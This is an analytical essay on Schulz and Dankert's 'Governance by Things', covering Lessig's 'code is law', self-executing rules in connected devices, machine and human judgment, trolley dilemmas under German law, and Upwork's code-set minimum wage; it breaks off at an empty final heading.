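# Wolfgang Schulz and Kevin Dankert on "Governance by Things" as a challenge to regulation by law

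## The article and the debate it joined

Governance by Things means steering behaviour in physical space through rules built into connected devices. Two German legal scholars, Wolfgang Schulz and Kevin Dankert, introduced the term in *‘Governance by Things’ as a challenge to regulation by law* (2016). They argue that software already sets much of what people can and cannot do online, and that connected objects will do the same in streets, homes and cars. They hold that rules in devices cannot replace law. They point out that people have predicted the end of law since at least the 1960s, when the sociologist Helmut Schelsky expected science and technology to end both politics and law, and that these predictions proved wrong. In their view, lawmakers should consider setting limits for the companies that write such rules, an approach they call second-order regulation.

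In 2016 Schulz and Dankert both worked at the Hans-Bredow-Institut for Media Research in Hamburg. Schulz, a professor of media law and public law at the University of Hamburg, had sat on its board of directors since 2001. According to the Hans-Bredow-Institut's profile *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Schulz*, he had also been a director of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin since February 2012. Dankert was a doctoral researcher whose thesis, according to HIIG's profile *Kevin Dankert*, dealt with the normative dimension of online user interfaces, roughly how a screen layout can work like a rule. The article came out on 30 June 2016 in Internet Policy Review, an open-access journal published by HIIG, where Schulz was a director. The journal received the manuscript in July 2015 and accepted it in March 2016, and most of its examples date from 2015 or earlier.

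The devices in question belong to the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects that can sense, process data, communicate and often act. Schulz and Dankert admit that the term has no generally accepted definition. An information scientist might stress automation, an economist the savings from replacing manual labour, and a sociologist the question of who gains and who loses. Their own interest is legal. Legal writing at the time dealt mostly with narrow questions, above all who pays when an autonomous car crashes, and they wanted to ask how such objects affect regulation by law in general.

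### Lessig and "code is law"

Schulz and Dankert start from the work of the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who developed a general theory of regulation in the late 1990s. Lessig took the title of *The Law of the Horse* (1999) from a remark by Judge Frank Easterbrook, who had told a conference on the law of cyberspace that the subject no more existed than a "law of the horse" did. Lessig replied that we can learn about regulation everywhere by studying cyberspace, because it shows how many things besides law regulate.

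Lessig identifies four constraints on behaviour. Law, such as a speed limit, works through the threat of punishment. Social norms also threaten punishment, but from a community rather than a government. Markets constrain by price. Architecture is "the physical world as we find it", including the parts that people have made, such as a wall that blocks a snooper's view or a highway and railway line that keep two neighbourhoods apart. Lessig adds in a note that law and norms punish after the act, while prices and architecture constrain at the moment of acting.

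Lawrence Lessig argues that code, meaning the software and hardware that make cyberspace what it is, plays the role there that architecture plays in physical space. Code determines, for example, whether a site requires a password and whether a purchase leaves traces. His main example is pornography. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, and so can obey a law against selling to minors. The same law failed online in 1999 because cyberspace was designed differently, and a website operator could not distinguish a child's request from an adult's.

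Law can also work through the other three constraints. A government that wants less smoking can ban it, which is direct regulation, but it can also tax cigarettes, pay for advertisements that change norms, or make manufacturers cut the nicotine. Lessig similarly proposed a statute requiring browser makers to include a "kids-mode" that would signal to sites that the user is a minor. The second-order regulation that Schulz and Dankert later proposed is an indirect method of this kind.

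The slogan "code is law" sums up the theory as a warning, and *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000), a short magazine essay, gives the reasons for it. The internet's basic protocols move data without regard to who sent it or what it contains, so many people concluded that governments could never control the network. Lessig thought this belief was dangerous because people can change code, and companies were already adding layers that identify users and rate content. He compared two designs for an online certificate. One lets a user prove that she is an adult without revealing anything else, while the other exposes everything on the certificate at every check. The people who write the code choose between such designs according to their incentives, and Lessig expected them to leave privacy out if neither the market nor the law rewarded it. He argued that private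 interests regulate cyberspace when government steps aside, so the only open question was whether the public would have a say in how it is regulated.

Schulz and Dankert read the slogan as a warning about a few decision-makers in private companies, and explicitly not about technology as a force of its own. This reading is fair but selective, because Lessig worried about the state as well. He asked how far government should be allowed to go in steering people through code, and thought constitutional law did not yet offer a good answer. His question applies to any plan for lawmakers to use the code in devices, including Schulz and Dankert's.

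### Contracts in the place of markets

Schulz and Dankert also work with four factors, but theirs are social norms, law, contracts and code. The list came out of earlier research on social media that defined "governance" broadly. In *Mapping the Frontiers of Governance in Social Media*, Schulz, Schmidt and colleagues (2011) used the word for the norms, rules and laws that guide and restrain activity in society, together with "factual restrictions of similar effect", and stressed that the state is only one of the parties involved. Software can be on the list only because this definition includes factual restrictions.

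The list of four pillars also changes within that paper. The opening pages list state regulation, market forces, social norms and code, much as Lessig does, but the research plan lists law, contracts, design and social norms. It defines contracts as private ordering (the making and enforcing of rules by private parties) and rules that platforms and users generate. The new list reappears in HIIG's *Research Agenda* (2014) as the framework of a project on social media that Schulz led. In *Approaching Social Media Governance*, Oermann, Lose and colleagues (2014) tried out the approach on a single act, uploading a photo to Facebook.

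| Factor in Schulz and Dankert | Who sets it | How it binds | Counterpart in Lessig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Social groups | Sanctions such as isolation | Norms |
| Law | The legislator | Legal penalties | Law |
| Contracts | The provider | Contractual penalties | None (he has markets, which bind by price) |
| Code | The provider | Limits on what a user can do, and nudges | Architecture, which in cyberspace means code |

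Schulz and Dankert replace markets with contracts in Lessig's list of four factors. In a footnote, they say that markets lie on "another ontological level" and refer the reader to Oermann and colleagues. The phrase is opaque, but Lessig's description of markets may explain it. He wrote that they are "constituted by property and contract law" and operate within what social norms allow. On that view, a price is the product of other rules and doesn't belong in the same list as those rules. A contract, by contrast, prescribes conduct as a statute does, and Schulz and Dankert call it a surrogate of law. Contracts also suit the subject because someone who uses a free social network encounters few prices but many terms of use. Including them makes it clear that the provider alone sets two of the four factors.

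This change to Lessig's scheme has a drawback, as one of the article's own examples shows. Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, changed its software so that some users could no longer enter a wage below four US dollars, and it introduced a minimum of three dollars for everybody. It did this by editing its source code, whereas Germany got a federal minimum wage only in 2015, after a long political struggle. Some low-qualified workers then dropped out of the market because clients hired slightly better-qualified people from other countries instead. Upwork takes a percentage of wages, so its motives were open to question. Schulz and Dankert use the case to show that designers can use code to pursue their own interests, although they call the wider point about a shift of power to companies tentative. But those workers were excluded by a price. Lessig's scheme can account for that, since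 he would describe code as acting on a market, which in turn acts on people. In the later scheme, markets serve only as background that explains why certain providers become so powerful.

### From narrowed roads to connected devices

Schulz and Dankert reuse an example from Dankert's earlier work, in which a village wants to keep lorries out. The village can put up a sign, which is regulation by law. A driver can ignore the sign, get through, and perhaps pay a fine. Or the village can build embankments that narrow the road so that only cars fit. This is regulation by architecture, in which physical surroundings constrain behaviour, and it works whether or not the driver is willing to obey. Towns also use this method for less innocent purposes. Schulz and Dankert mention fittings that keep skateboarders off certain surfaces and spikes that stop homeless people from sleeping in certain places.

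Writers on code confined themselves to virtual space, which is odd if a built object can regulate as firmly as software. Schulz and Dankert offer two reasons. The first is scale. Digital markets tend towards monopoly because a service gains value as more people use it (network effects), so a change to one company's code can reach millions of users at once, without democratic control over the company, whereas an embankment affects the traffic of one village. The second is that code is easier to test and change. A company can nudge its users without their noticing, analyse the results and adjust the software repeatedly, which nobody can do to the same extent with concrete.

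Code and architecture were never quite as separate as this account implies. Lessig wrote of "this code, or architecture" as if the words were interchangeable, and he could refer to a cigarette's nicotine as its "code". *Regulation by Software* (2005) argues the opposite, that Lessig was wrong to equate software with physical architecture because software is a type of regulation in its own right. It works by rules, it can be opaque, people cannot ignore it, and it can fail suddenly. This argument helps Schulz and Dankert more than a strict division between virtual and physical space would, because if these features belong to software itself, they should be present in any object it controls.

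Sensors and actuators allow code to move from virtual space into physical things. Computers used to stay in one place and depended largely on people to enter data. Now sensors collect data about their surroundings, devices exchange it, and actuators (motors, locks, valves and other parts that turn a signal into a physical effect) carry out the response. Schulz and Dankert describe the result as a narrowing gap between reality and the data about it. In the village example, if every lorry had a satellite receiver and software that cut the engine on roads closed to heavy vehicles, the driver would face a barrier as physical as the embankment. It would still be software, though, so the manufacturer could apply it to every such road in the country, study it in use, and revise it the following week. Both of the old reasons for treating code as a matter of virtual space therefore no longer hold.

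In 2016 this was largely a forecast. Schulz and Dankert borrow the term "ambient law" from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt for a world in which legal norms are built into the surroundings. They could find glimpses of such a world only in demonstration cities in Saudi Arabia and South Korea. The European Commission had published a 14-point action plan on the Internet of Things in 2009, beginning with principles for its governance, and expected drastic changes within about five to fifteen years. Schulz and Dankert concede that there were still few actual problem cases.

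### What law is for, and what things might do to it

Schulz and Dankert draw on three older theorists to explain what law does, which one has to know to judge whether anything could substitute for it. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons held that law integrates society by easing potential conflicts, and that to do so it has to solve problems of legitimation, interpretation and enforcement. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that law lets people form stable expectations in a complex world by sorting conduct into lawful and unlawful. The American jurist Karl Llewellyn listed five "law jobs", including preventing disruptive conflict within a community and providing a way to settle disputes.

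Schulz and Dankert identify conflict resolution as the common denominator, and add that politics can build on it to govern. They also stress that modern law is written. Writing allowed rulers to apply one rule to masses of people they would never meet, but readers had only the text to tell them what a rule meant, so lawyers had to develop methods of interpretation to keep the law predictable. By these standards, code already performs part of law's function, since it rules out some acts and makes others more likely. Parsons's three problems are the most useful test of how large that part is. A device that carries out its own rule solves the problem of enforcement but leaves the other two unsolved.

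Governance by Things, in the authors' definition, is what follows if "code is law" enters the physical world with all its consequences. They name four challenges that it poses for regulation by law:

1. Makers of devices need explicit rules for situations that the law has so far left without any, such as a crash in which somebody is bound to be hurt.
2. Applying a legal norm to a case also develops the meaning of the norm, and a self-executing rule takes effect through the device with no such step.
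3. Private ordering, already common online, extends to physical objects and the spaces around them.
4. Technology is imperfect, and errors or tampering in a connected device can do physical harm.

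## Can rules built into things replace law?

Schulz and Dankert argue that rules built into things cannot replace law, although they grant that a device can stop a breach before it happens, which no statute can do. Law, they write, provides only "psychic compulsion", by which they mean that the prospect of a penalty gives people a motive to obey. When the motive is too weak, a person breaks the rule, and the penalty that follows does not undo the breach. They cite a paradox noted by the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, that officials carry out a sanction only where the law has already failed to produce the conduct it aimed at. At best, the sanction changes what people do next time.

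### A fine, or a car that will not start

Schulz and Dankert use the seat belt as an example. A statute requires drivers to buckle up, and the police enforce it. A driver who ignores the statute can still drive, for years if no officer notices, and any fine comes only after the driver has driven unbelted. A smart car could instead keep the engine off until its sensors detect a fastened belt. This rule is self-executing because nobody has to catch the driver, prove the offence or decide on a penalty.

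Schulz and Dankert describe the change using a distinction from Mireille Hildebrandt, who adapted it from the philosopher John Searle. People can follow or break a regulative rule, whereas a constitutive rule, in this usage, makes an action impossible unless the rule's conditions are met. The belt statute is regulative. Once the same rule is built into the ignition, it becomes constitutive, because the car will not move unless the belt is fastened.

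The United States had tried this four decades before the article presented it as something smart cars could do. Federal regulators brought in an ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting while the belts were unfastened, and Congress barred it in 1974. The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword, in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019), reports that the Department of Transportation had expected the device to save 7,000 lives a year and prevent 340,000 injuries. He quotes two historians of the episode, Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, who found that legislators saw the car as a private space, unlike a workplace or a bus. So Congress gave up a rule that would probably have worked because it disliked how the rule worked, not because it thought the forecast was wrong. The episode supports Schulz and Dankert in one respect, since Congress decided by law whether the self-executing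 rule could stay in the cars.

A seat-belt warning chime is a harder case for Schulz and Dankert. It sounds automatically, but the driver can ignore it. Fastening the belt still depends on the driver's motives, so the chime is closer to Kelsen's sanction than to the interlock. Schulz and Dankert count such nudges as part of code and call code self-executing, but a nudge is delivered automatically without carrying out the rule. When they discuss nudges directly, they draw a different contrast with law, which is that nobody interprets the rule for the case at hand. Brownsword instead places technologies on a spectrum. At the soft end, surveillance makes detection more likely but leaves people able to disobey. At the hard end, technology removes the practical option of disobeying. Only technology at the hard end is a serious candidate for replacing law.

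### Judgment and tacit knowledge

Even a perfect interlock would only enforce a rule, and Schulz and Dankert doubt that devices could also interpret one. A judge who decides whether somebody acted in good faith also helps settle what good faith means, and many such decisions adapt an old text to a changing society. Judges can do this because they draw on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell." But algorithms "always use explicit knowledge". On this view, a programmer has to state a rule before a machine can follow it, and nobody can state completely what fairness requires.

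The word "always" was already doubtful in 2016. Schulz and Dankert cite the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who had argued a decade earlier that computers could not take over driving because drivers rely on tacit knowledge. They concede that autonomous cars had proved the contrary. Machine learning made this possible, because engineers can train a system on a huge number of examples instead of writing down what a cyclist looks like from behind in the rain. Afterwards they often cannot say what rule the system has arrived at. The result is much like tacit knowledge, in that it works but nobody can write it out.

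Schulz and Dankert fall back on the narrower claim that cars in 2015 test drives kept slavishly to the traffic rules and couldn't tell when a sensible driver would break one. The problem persisted for some years. For *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (2021), Tennant, Neels and colleagues analysed Britain's Highway Code and interviewed people building self-driving cars. By then Waymo was running driverless taxis in part of Phoenix, Arizona, in good weather, but a computer scientist at another company still wanted to know how to put "all the unwritten rules of the road" into code. He complained that the law often determines liability only after a crash. "You cannot work like this in a robotic car," he said. "Tell me in advance!" A machine learning researcher remarked that the driver's handbook doesn't mention people who cross the street on a skateboard.

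British road rules leave a lot to the driver's judgment. The Highway Code separates what people "must" do, or risk prosecution, from what they "should" do. Drivers may need to break a rule to let an ambulance pass, although the Code also advises them to avoid mounting the kerb. Tennant and colleagues expect software to make flexible rules strict. Their interviews record what developers found difficult around 2021, which is poor evidence of a permanent limit on machines. Part of the difficulty also concerns permission rather than knowledge, because even if a car could predict when a good driver would mount the kerb, it would remain an open question whether its maker may program it to do so.

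Language models allow a more direct test, because they learn law from text and nobody codes the doctrines into them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, which was also how law students had responded. The judges had been swayed by sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran called the model a formalist, and none of the prompts they tried made it decide more like a judge.

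GPT-4o was rigid, much as Schulz and Dankert would have predicted, but their explanation of why machines are rigid fails, because nobody gave the model an explicit rule about precedent. It is unclear how far this result generalizes, as it comes from one case and one model, and far stronger models have appeared since. It is also unclear whether the judges did better, because many people would call it bias if a judge let an appealing portrait of the accused outweigh precedent.

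Eric Posner returned to the comparison in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he described a further experiment on choice of law, where a court must decide which jurisdiction's rules govern a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner thought this might be a weakness as well as a strength, since law students also apply the law rigidly, and he asked whether people would want them as judges.

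Judges have begun to use these systems, mostly as occasional aids. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey that approached a random sample of 502 federal judges. Only 112 answered, so the figures are rough. Of those, 61.6 per cent used at least one AI tool in their judicial work and 5.4 per cent used one daily, according to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI* (2026). In an example from Posner's lecture, an appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful and disclosed it in writing, but kept the power to decide the case, which was decided on other grounds.

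### Who may set a rule aside

That power supports Schulz and Dankert's conclusion better than tacit knowledge does. A car that could tell as reliably as any driver when to cross a solid line would still have no authority to change what the line means for anyone else. When a court makes an exception, its decision has legal force, the losing side can usually appeal, and later courts have to take it into account. Posner similarly argued that courts belong to a hierarchy and respond to political and social pressure, and that it would be hard to fit a machine into that structure. He also doubted that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer. The University of Chicago Law School quotes him as saying of a case that could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so ..."

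Hildebrandt (2020) argues in *Code-Driven Law* that legal texts use open words such as "reasonable", so people can always dispute what a rule requires. An independent court then settles the dispute and gives reasons, and neither the legislature nor the administration has the final say on what the rule means. Software cannot run on ambiguous instructions, so whoever translates a norm into code must fix its meaning beforehand, and that meaning then applies to every case the program handles. In Hildebrandt's account, enacting, interpreting and applying a rule become a single step. Programmers can add exceptions, but only for circumstances they foresee. Vague legal language lets people argue that a rule should not apply to them in circumstances nobody foresaw.

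Learning systems can adapt to new data, but Hildebrandt replies that somebody still has to decide in advance what a system's output will trigger. A car may learn to detect a tired driver, but an insurer has to choose the level of fatigue at which the premium goes up. Nor can anyone train a system on data from the future. This reply works well for a model that feeds a score into a fixed threshold, but less well for a language model, which can apply a word like "reasonable" without a more precise definition and weigh facts that nobody listed beforehand.

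The demand that people be able to contest the result remains even as technology improves. A society could decide to give a machine's rulings legal force. Posner pointed to an early version of this, the American Arbitration Association's AI-driven arbitration platform. But arbitration binds the parties because they agreed to it and because the law upholds such agreements, so even there the machine's authority comes from law.

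### Failure and tampering

Schulz and Dankert's second reason for their answer is that technology breaks. In 2015 security researchers showed that they could control some functions of cars over the internet, and in one demonstration they disabled a Jeep on a highway. "Smart guns" recognise their owners and might one day fire only in self-defence, but Schulz and Dankert expect criminals to find ways around the lock. Ordinary bugs matter too. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, could not refinance his mortgage because an automated credit system flagged his application. A similar error in a connected device could hurt somebody. Schulz and Dankert conclude that law must still deter people from misusing technology, and that it has an educational role in shaping what people regard as acceptable.

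This is a weaker argument against replacing law than it seems. Law often fails too, as when people drive without seat belts, and a flawed device could still save more lives than a fine. A fair comparison would cover how often each fails and how much harm results, but Schulz and Dankert do not attempt one.

"Governance by Things" could have said more about how devices fail. A driver who breaks a rule does so once, in one car, whereas a software error can affect everyone who depends on the software. Hildebrandt cites a Swedish case in which a malfunctioning system stopped welfare payments to as many as 70,000 unemployed people. Self-execution makes such errors harder to catch because no official looks at the case. A police officer who stops an unbelted driver can see that the buckle is broken and the passenger needs a hospital. If the buckle sensor fails in a car with an interlock, the car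 will not move. Somebody then needs the power to switch the rule off and the duty to compensate those it harmed, and law is needed to assign both.

### When nobody can break the rule

The strongest objection to Schulz and Dankert starts from their own view that law exists to resolve conflicts. If a device makes the harmful act impossible, there is no breach, no victim and nothing for a court to interpret, so it would not matter that machines are bad at interpretation.

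Brownsword states this position most fully and calls it technological management. In December 2018 the sighting of an unauthorised drone closed London's Gatwick airport for two days. The government promised new police powers and a three-mile no-fly zone, while others asked for technology that would keep drones away or bring them down. The prohibition was of little use to the stranded passengers, because somebody had been willing to break it. Brownsword reasons the same way about drivers who use their phones. If a design disabled the phone, there would be no offence to punish, and once cars drive themselves the prohibition loses its purpose. Brownsword distinguishes legal rules, which concern what people ought to do, from hard technology, which concerns what they can do.

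Brownsword does not recommend this for everything, out of concern that officials who ask only what works will treat human rights and dignity as one more interest to balance. Brownsword argues that law has become one part of a wider "regulatory environment", and that in some places the other parts do the regulating, but does not insist on calling code law. This challenges the unqualified statement that things cannot replace law, since they might do so for a particular act, such as flying a drone over a runway.

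Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, reply that the rule still exists but now applies to somebody else. They use Brownsword's example of a golf cart. Players used to face a penalty if they broke the rule about keeping to the path. When satellite positioning keeps the cart on the path, players have no rule to obey, but the people responsible for the cart's settings have to get them right. Ződi and Bódig therefore think it misleading to call such technology "non-normative", as Brownsword does, and they consider it premature for another scholar to announce the "death of law". The American seat belt interlock fits their analysis because drivers no longer had a choice about the belt, while manufacturers had a new legal duty.

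Ződi and Bódig also criticize Hildebrandt on a point that applies equally to Schulz and Dankert. They argue that the picture of a judge interpreting an open term comes from old fields such as contract and criminal law, while much of modern law consists of detailed technical requirements, such as a duty to fit buildings with a fire alarm of a certain specification. Such rules leave little to interpret, and regulators could turn many of them into checklists or algorithms. If Ződi and Bódig are right, devices can take over much more of this technical law than an argument about fairness and good faith would suggest. But they worry that fewer breaches mean fewer disputes, which gives courts fewer chances to steer the law's development. They also see no guarantee that public authorities will keep control of the companies that design the technology.

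Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes giving devices some of what they lack by surrounding them with institutions. The paper describes an office building where separate AI agents act for the operator, the tenants and the electricity grid. A verifier, which is a program with a thermal model of the building, checks the agents' commands and blocks any that break certain basic rules before they reach the equipment.

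In Ghoroghi's worked example, the grid's agent requests a cut of 120 kilowatts at 13:20 for that afternoon, and the building has 60 seconds to commit. The operator's agent offers 150 kilowatts by cooling the rooms less. The verifier predicts 27.5 degrees on the top floor, with a margin of error of one degree. The worst case of 28.5 exceeds the absolute ceiling of 28, so the verifier blocks the plan and returns its reasons. The agent then proposes to cool the building beforehand and deliver only the 120 kilowatts. This lowers the worst case to 27.9, and the plan passes with 13 seconds left. The block prevents an hour of overheating for the occupants, which a penalty would only have put a price on.

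Ghoroghi allows blocking only for harms that are immediate, that fall on people who cannot renegotiate, and that the verifier can check within seconds. The building's carbon budget is harder to predict, so auditors check it afterwards. An operator who thinks a refusal was wrong can appeal to human adjudicators, who examine the verifier's calibration record and can award compensation.

The design exists only on paper, and Ghoroghi notes that real thermal models often have wider margins than one degree. It is still the most careful attempt here to let a device enforce rules, and Ghoroghi concedes most of what Schulz and Dankert wanted. Ghoroghi calls the 28-degree ceiling a political choice, and changing it requires human approval. Humans also hear appeals, but they could not do so within the 60 seconds that the grid allows. If a faulty sensor leads the verifier to block a harmless plan, the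 operator loses that afternoon's payment and disputes the decision later. The remedy for a device's mistake therefore comes after the mistake, just as Kelsen said sanctions come after the breach.

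## Who decides the rules that things carry?

When a driver has one second to choose between hitting one person and hitting another, no statute prescribes the choice, and a court reviews it afterwards. Schulz and Dankert argue that a self-driving car upsets this arrangement because its maker has to settle the choice before selling the car. They write that for such machines "necessity needs law", reversing the old maxim that necessity has no law.

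### The plank and the trolley

The plank of Carneades is the classic illustration of the old maxim. Two shipwrecked sailors find a plank that can keep only one afloat. The sailor who reached it second pushes the other off and survives, and the question is whether he committed murder. Immanuel Kant thought that the sailor had done wrong but that punishing him was pointless, since the threat of a later death sentence cannot outweigh the fear of drowning now. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a track where it will kill one. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, would pull the lever.

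Criminal lawyers have usually asked whether a person who causes a death in such cases can be punished. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a motorist who can no longer stop and can only steer towards one person or another. He asked whether a court could punish the motorist for the death and answered "certainly not", an answer that gives the motorist no guidance on where to steer. Schulz and Dankert see merit in this silence, because the law can keep the prohibition on killing intact and still spare a person who faced an impossible choice. American criminal law does this through a "choice of evils" defence, and German law has a comparable rule for conflicting duties.

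A car maker cannot wait for a court to decide, because its engineers write the rule long before the crash, for every car of that model. Their own lives are not in danger, so Kant's reason for leniency does not cover them. Leaving the matter out of the program would not avoid the choice, because a car that always brakes in its lane also follows a rule about who gets hurt. So does a car that picks at random, an option that Schulz and Dankert mention in a footnote. They also see an opportunity, because a human driver's reaction in such a moment is close to arbitrary, and a rule that people have debated beforehand could be better.

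Schulz and Dankert's phrase "principles of justification" blurs a distinction between justification and excuse that would have helped them. An excused act, unlike a justified one, remains unlawful, but the person who did it is not blamed. An Ethics Commission that Germany's transport ministry set up in 2016 took the view that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, though not necessarily culpably. Such an excuse depends on the pressure on one person at one moment, so a company can hardly claim it in advance for a whole fleet. Existing law therefore gives makers no guidance for many of these choices.

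### What people want the car to do

Schulz and Dankert rely for public opinion on *Autonomous Vehicles Need Experimental Ethics*, in which Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) report three online surveys. They ran the surveys in June 2015 and paid each participant 25 cents. In the first, 402 people read about a car that could save either one or ten pedestrians by swerving into a barrier and killing its occupant. The researchers varied whether a human or the car made the decision, and whether participants pictured themselves or a stranger in the car. In the second, 310 people divided 100 points among cars programmed always to stay on course, always to swerve, or to choose at random. In the third, 201 people considered the case with ten pedestrians.

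In the third survey, 75 per cent of participants thought it more moral to swerve, but only 65 per cent expected makers to program cars that way. In the second survey, people gave the self-sacrificing car more points when they thought of others riding in it than when they thought of buying it themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which people agree on what would be best for everyone but each has a private reason not to do it.

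Schulz and Dankert were most interested in the answers about law. Participants in the first survey were more willing to accept a law requiring the sacrifice from self-driving cars than from human drivers, and Schulz and Dankert conclude that the participants' intuition in favour of regulating the cars "seems to be right". The data support a weaker conclusion, because participants generally did not want the law to compel the sacrifice at all. The difference between cars and drivers also came mostly from people who pictured a stranger in the car, and it was not statistically significant among those who pictured themselves inside.

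Later studies again found a preference for saving the larger number. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) reports it from an experiment in which people drove a virtual car, so they had to act rather than rate somebody else's action. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues, more than two million people responded to scenarios, and most wanted the car to spare five people rather than one. Some scenarios set children against the elderly, or doctors against the homeless, which raised the question of whether a car should consider who its victims would be. These findings don't settle what the rule should be, and Bonnefon and colleagues say that surveys should inform the rules but not determine them.

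### What the German constitution allows

Germany's constitution may forbid what most of these respondents preferred. Schulz and Dankert touch on this when they write that a legal duty on drivers to sacrifice themselves would probably be unconstitutional, citing the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* on hijacked aircraft.

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a plane, circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. In response to this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament passed a law in 2005 that let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if somebody intended to use it to kill people. The Court declared the provision void on two grounds. The constitution did not allow the federation to use military weapons in such a disaster, and shooting down the plane would violate the human dignity of the passengers and crew,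 because the state would kill them "as a means to save others" and so treat them as objects. The Court rejected the argument that they were going to die anyway, because a person's dignity does not depend on how long that person has left to live. It called the idea that passengers consent by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". It also stressed that the minister would have to decide within minutes on doubtful information. Shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board would not have violated human dignity.

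The Court ruled out a statute that made the killing lawful beforehand, but left open how criminal law should treat a minister who gave the order anyway. This is awkward for Schulz and Dankert, although they cite the judgment with approval, because the one time the German legislature tried to regulate a case of necessity by statute, the Court struck the statute down. Parliament can still forbid certain choices, but it may be unable to specify whom a machine should kill.

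It is debatable whether the ruling extends to cars. The passengers in a hijacked plane are particular people who will almost certainly die if the air force fires, while a programmer compares probabilities of injury to people nobody can yet identify. The Ethics Commission recognized this difference in its 2017 report. It reasoned that if a program lowers the risk for all road users equally, then keeping the number of victims down was in everyone's interest beforehand, including those who later die. Yet it refused to conclude that lives may be offset against each other, and it acknowledged disagreement among its experts. Under its rules, programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who had no part in creating them.

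Parliament then passed the Autonomous Driving Act in July 2021, the first comprehensive national law on the subject. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge describe the Act's three principles for accidents in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022). The car's system must aim to avoid and reduce harm. It must put human life above other interests, such as property. Where some risk to human life is unavoidable, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

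The act does not define personal characteristics, so Kriebitz and colleagues ask whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from a pedestrian who obeys the law. The act also lacks a clear rule on whether the car may base its choice on the number of people who would be harmed, as in the trolley problem. They think it plausible that parliament shared the Court's opposition to offsetting lives, but developers need a definite rule to program the car. Kriebitz and colleagues argue that the public sector, not companies, should set that rule.

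### Are such cases too rare to matter?

A common objection is that trolley cases are too contrived to guide the design of real cars. Bonnefon and colleagues concede that such situations may be exceedingly rare, and their scenarios left out all uncertainty about who would die. Real cars face plenty of uncertainty, and *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs*, a 2019 review of autonomous vehicles, points out that inaccurate or delayed perception can keep a car from computing all possible outcomes in time. Most of the German act also concerns matters other than trolley cases. When something goes wrong, the car should enter a "risk-minimised state", stopping in the safest place it can reach and switching on its hazard lights.

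This is a good reason not to design a car around the trolley problem, but the necessity argument still holds. A car distributes risk whenever it chooses a path. When it passes between a cyclist and a lorry, for example, giving the cyclist more room brings it closer to the lorry. Human drivers judge this by feel, and traffic law at most sets a minimum distance. The maker has to specify the trade-off in numbers, which its cars then apply many times a day. Schulz and Dankert would have made a stronger case by starting with ordinary overtaking, because the choice there is clearly not hypothetical.

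### When a company sets the rule

Companies make such choices where the law leaves them open. Schulz and Dankert note that this private ordering has a long history. Industry associations have written rules for their members, and governments have sometimes deliberately given the associations that task.

Schulz and Dankert's main example of a rule that a company sets through code is Upwork's minimum wage. The economist Horton later published what appears to be the experiment behind it, in *Price Floors and Employer Preferences* (2017). The paper does not name the platform, but the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The Minimum Wage in an Online Job Market* (2018), describes it as "something like the Upwork platform", and the experiment's wage floors include the two that Schulz and Dankert report.

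The experiment covered 159,656 job openings. Three quarters had no minimum wage, and the platform randomly assigned the rest a minimum of two, three or four dollars an hour. It told neither employers nor workers. A worker who bid too little saw a message that a higher bid was needed, but not the exact amount.

On administrative jobs with a three-dollar floor, the hourly pay of those hired rose by about 25 per cent. Employers filled almost as many jobs as before, but they bought about 20 per cent fewer hours. Horton attributes roughly half of the fall in hours to employers switching to more productive workers, who finished sooner. The platform then introduced a three-dollar minimum for everyone. Workers who had been charging less raised their bids, and employers hired them much less often.

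Horton's results correct Schulz and Dankert's account in two places. Horton found no evidence that the affected workers were more likely to leave the market, and little sign that workers from other countries replaced them. In the experiment, the nationality of hires shifted measurably only under the four-dollar floor. Among jobs likely to pay little, the American share of hires rose from about 7 to 10 per cent, and the Bangladeshi share fell by 2.5 points from about 21 per cent. Employers mostly replaced less productive workers with more productive ones, largely regardless of country. The final version of the study, Horton's *Price Floors and Employer Preferences* (2025), also reports a loss that would not show up in a count of departing workers. After the general minimum came in, employers posted far fewer of the jobs that it would have affected.

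The suspicion about Upwork's motives also looks weaker. A platform that takes a percentage of wages gains little if hourly pay rises by a quarter while hours fall by a fifth, because the two changes roughly cancel. The secrecy is harder to defend. A company could secretly assign people different minimum wages at random by changing a check on a web form, which no parliament could do to its citizens.

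### The householder's right

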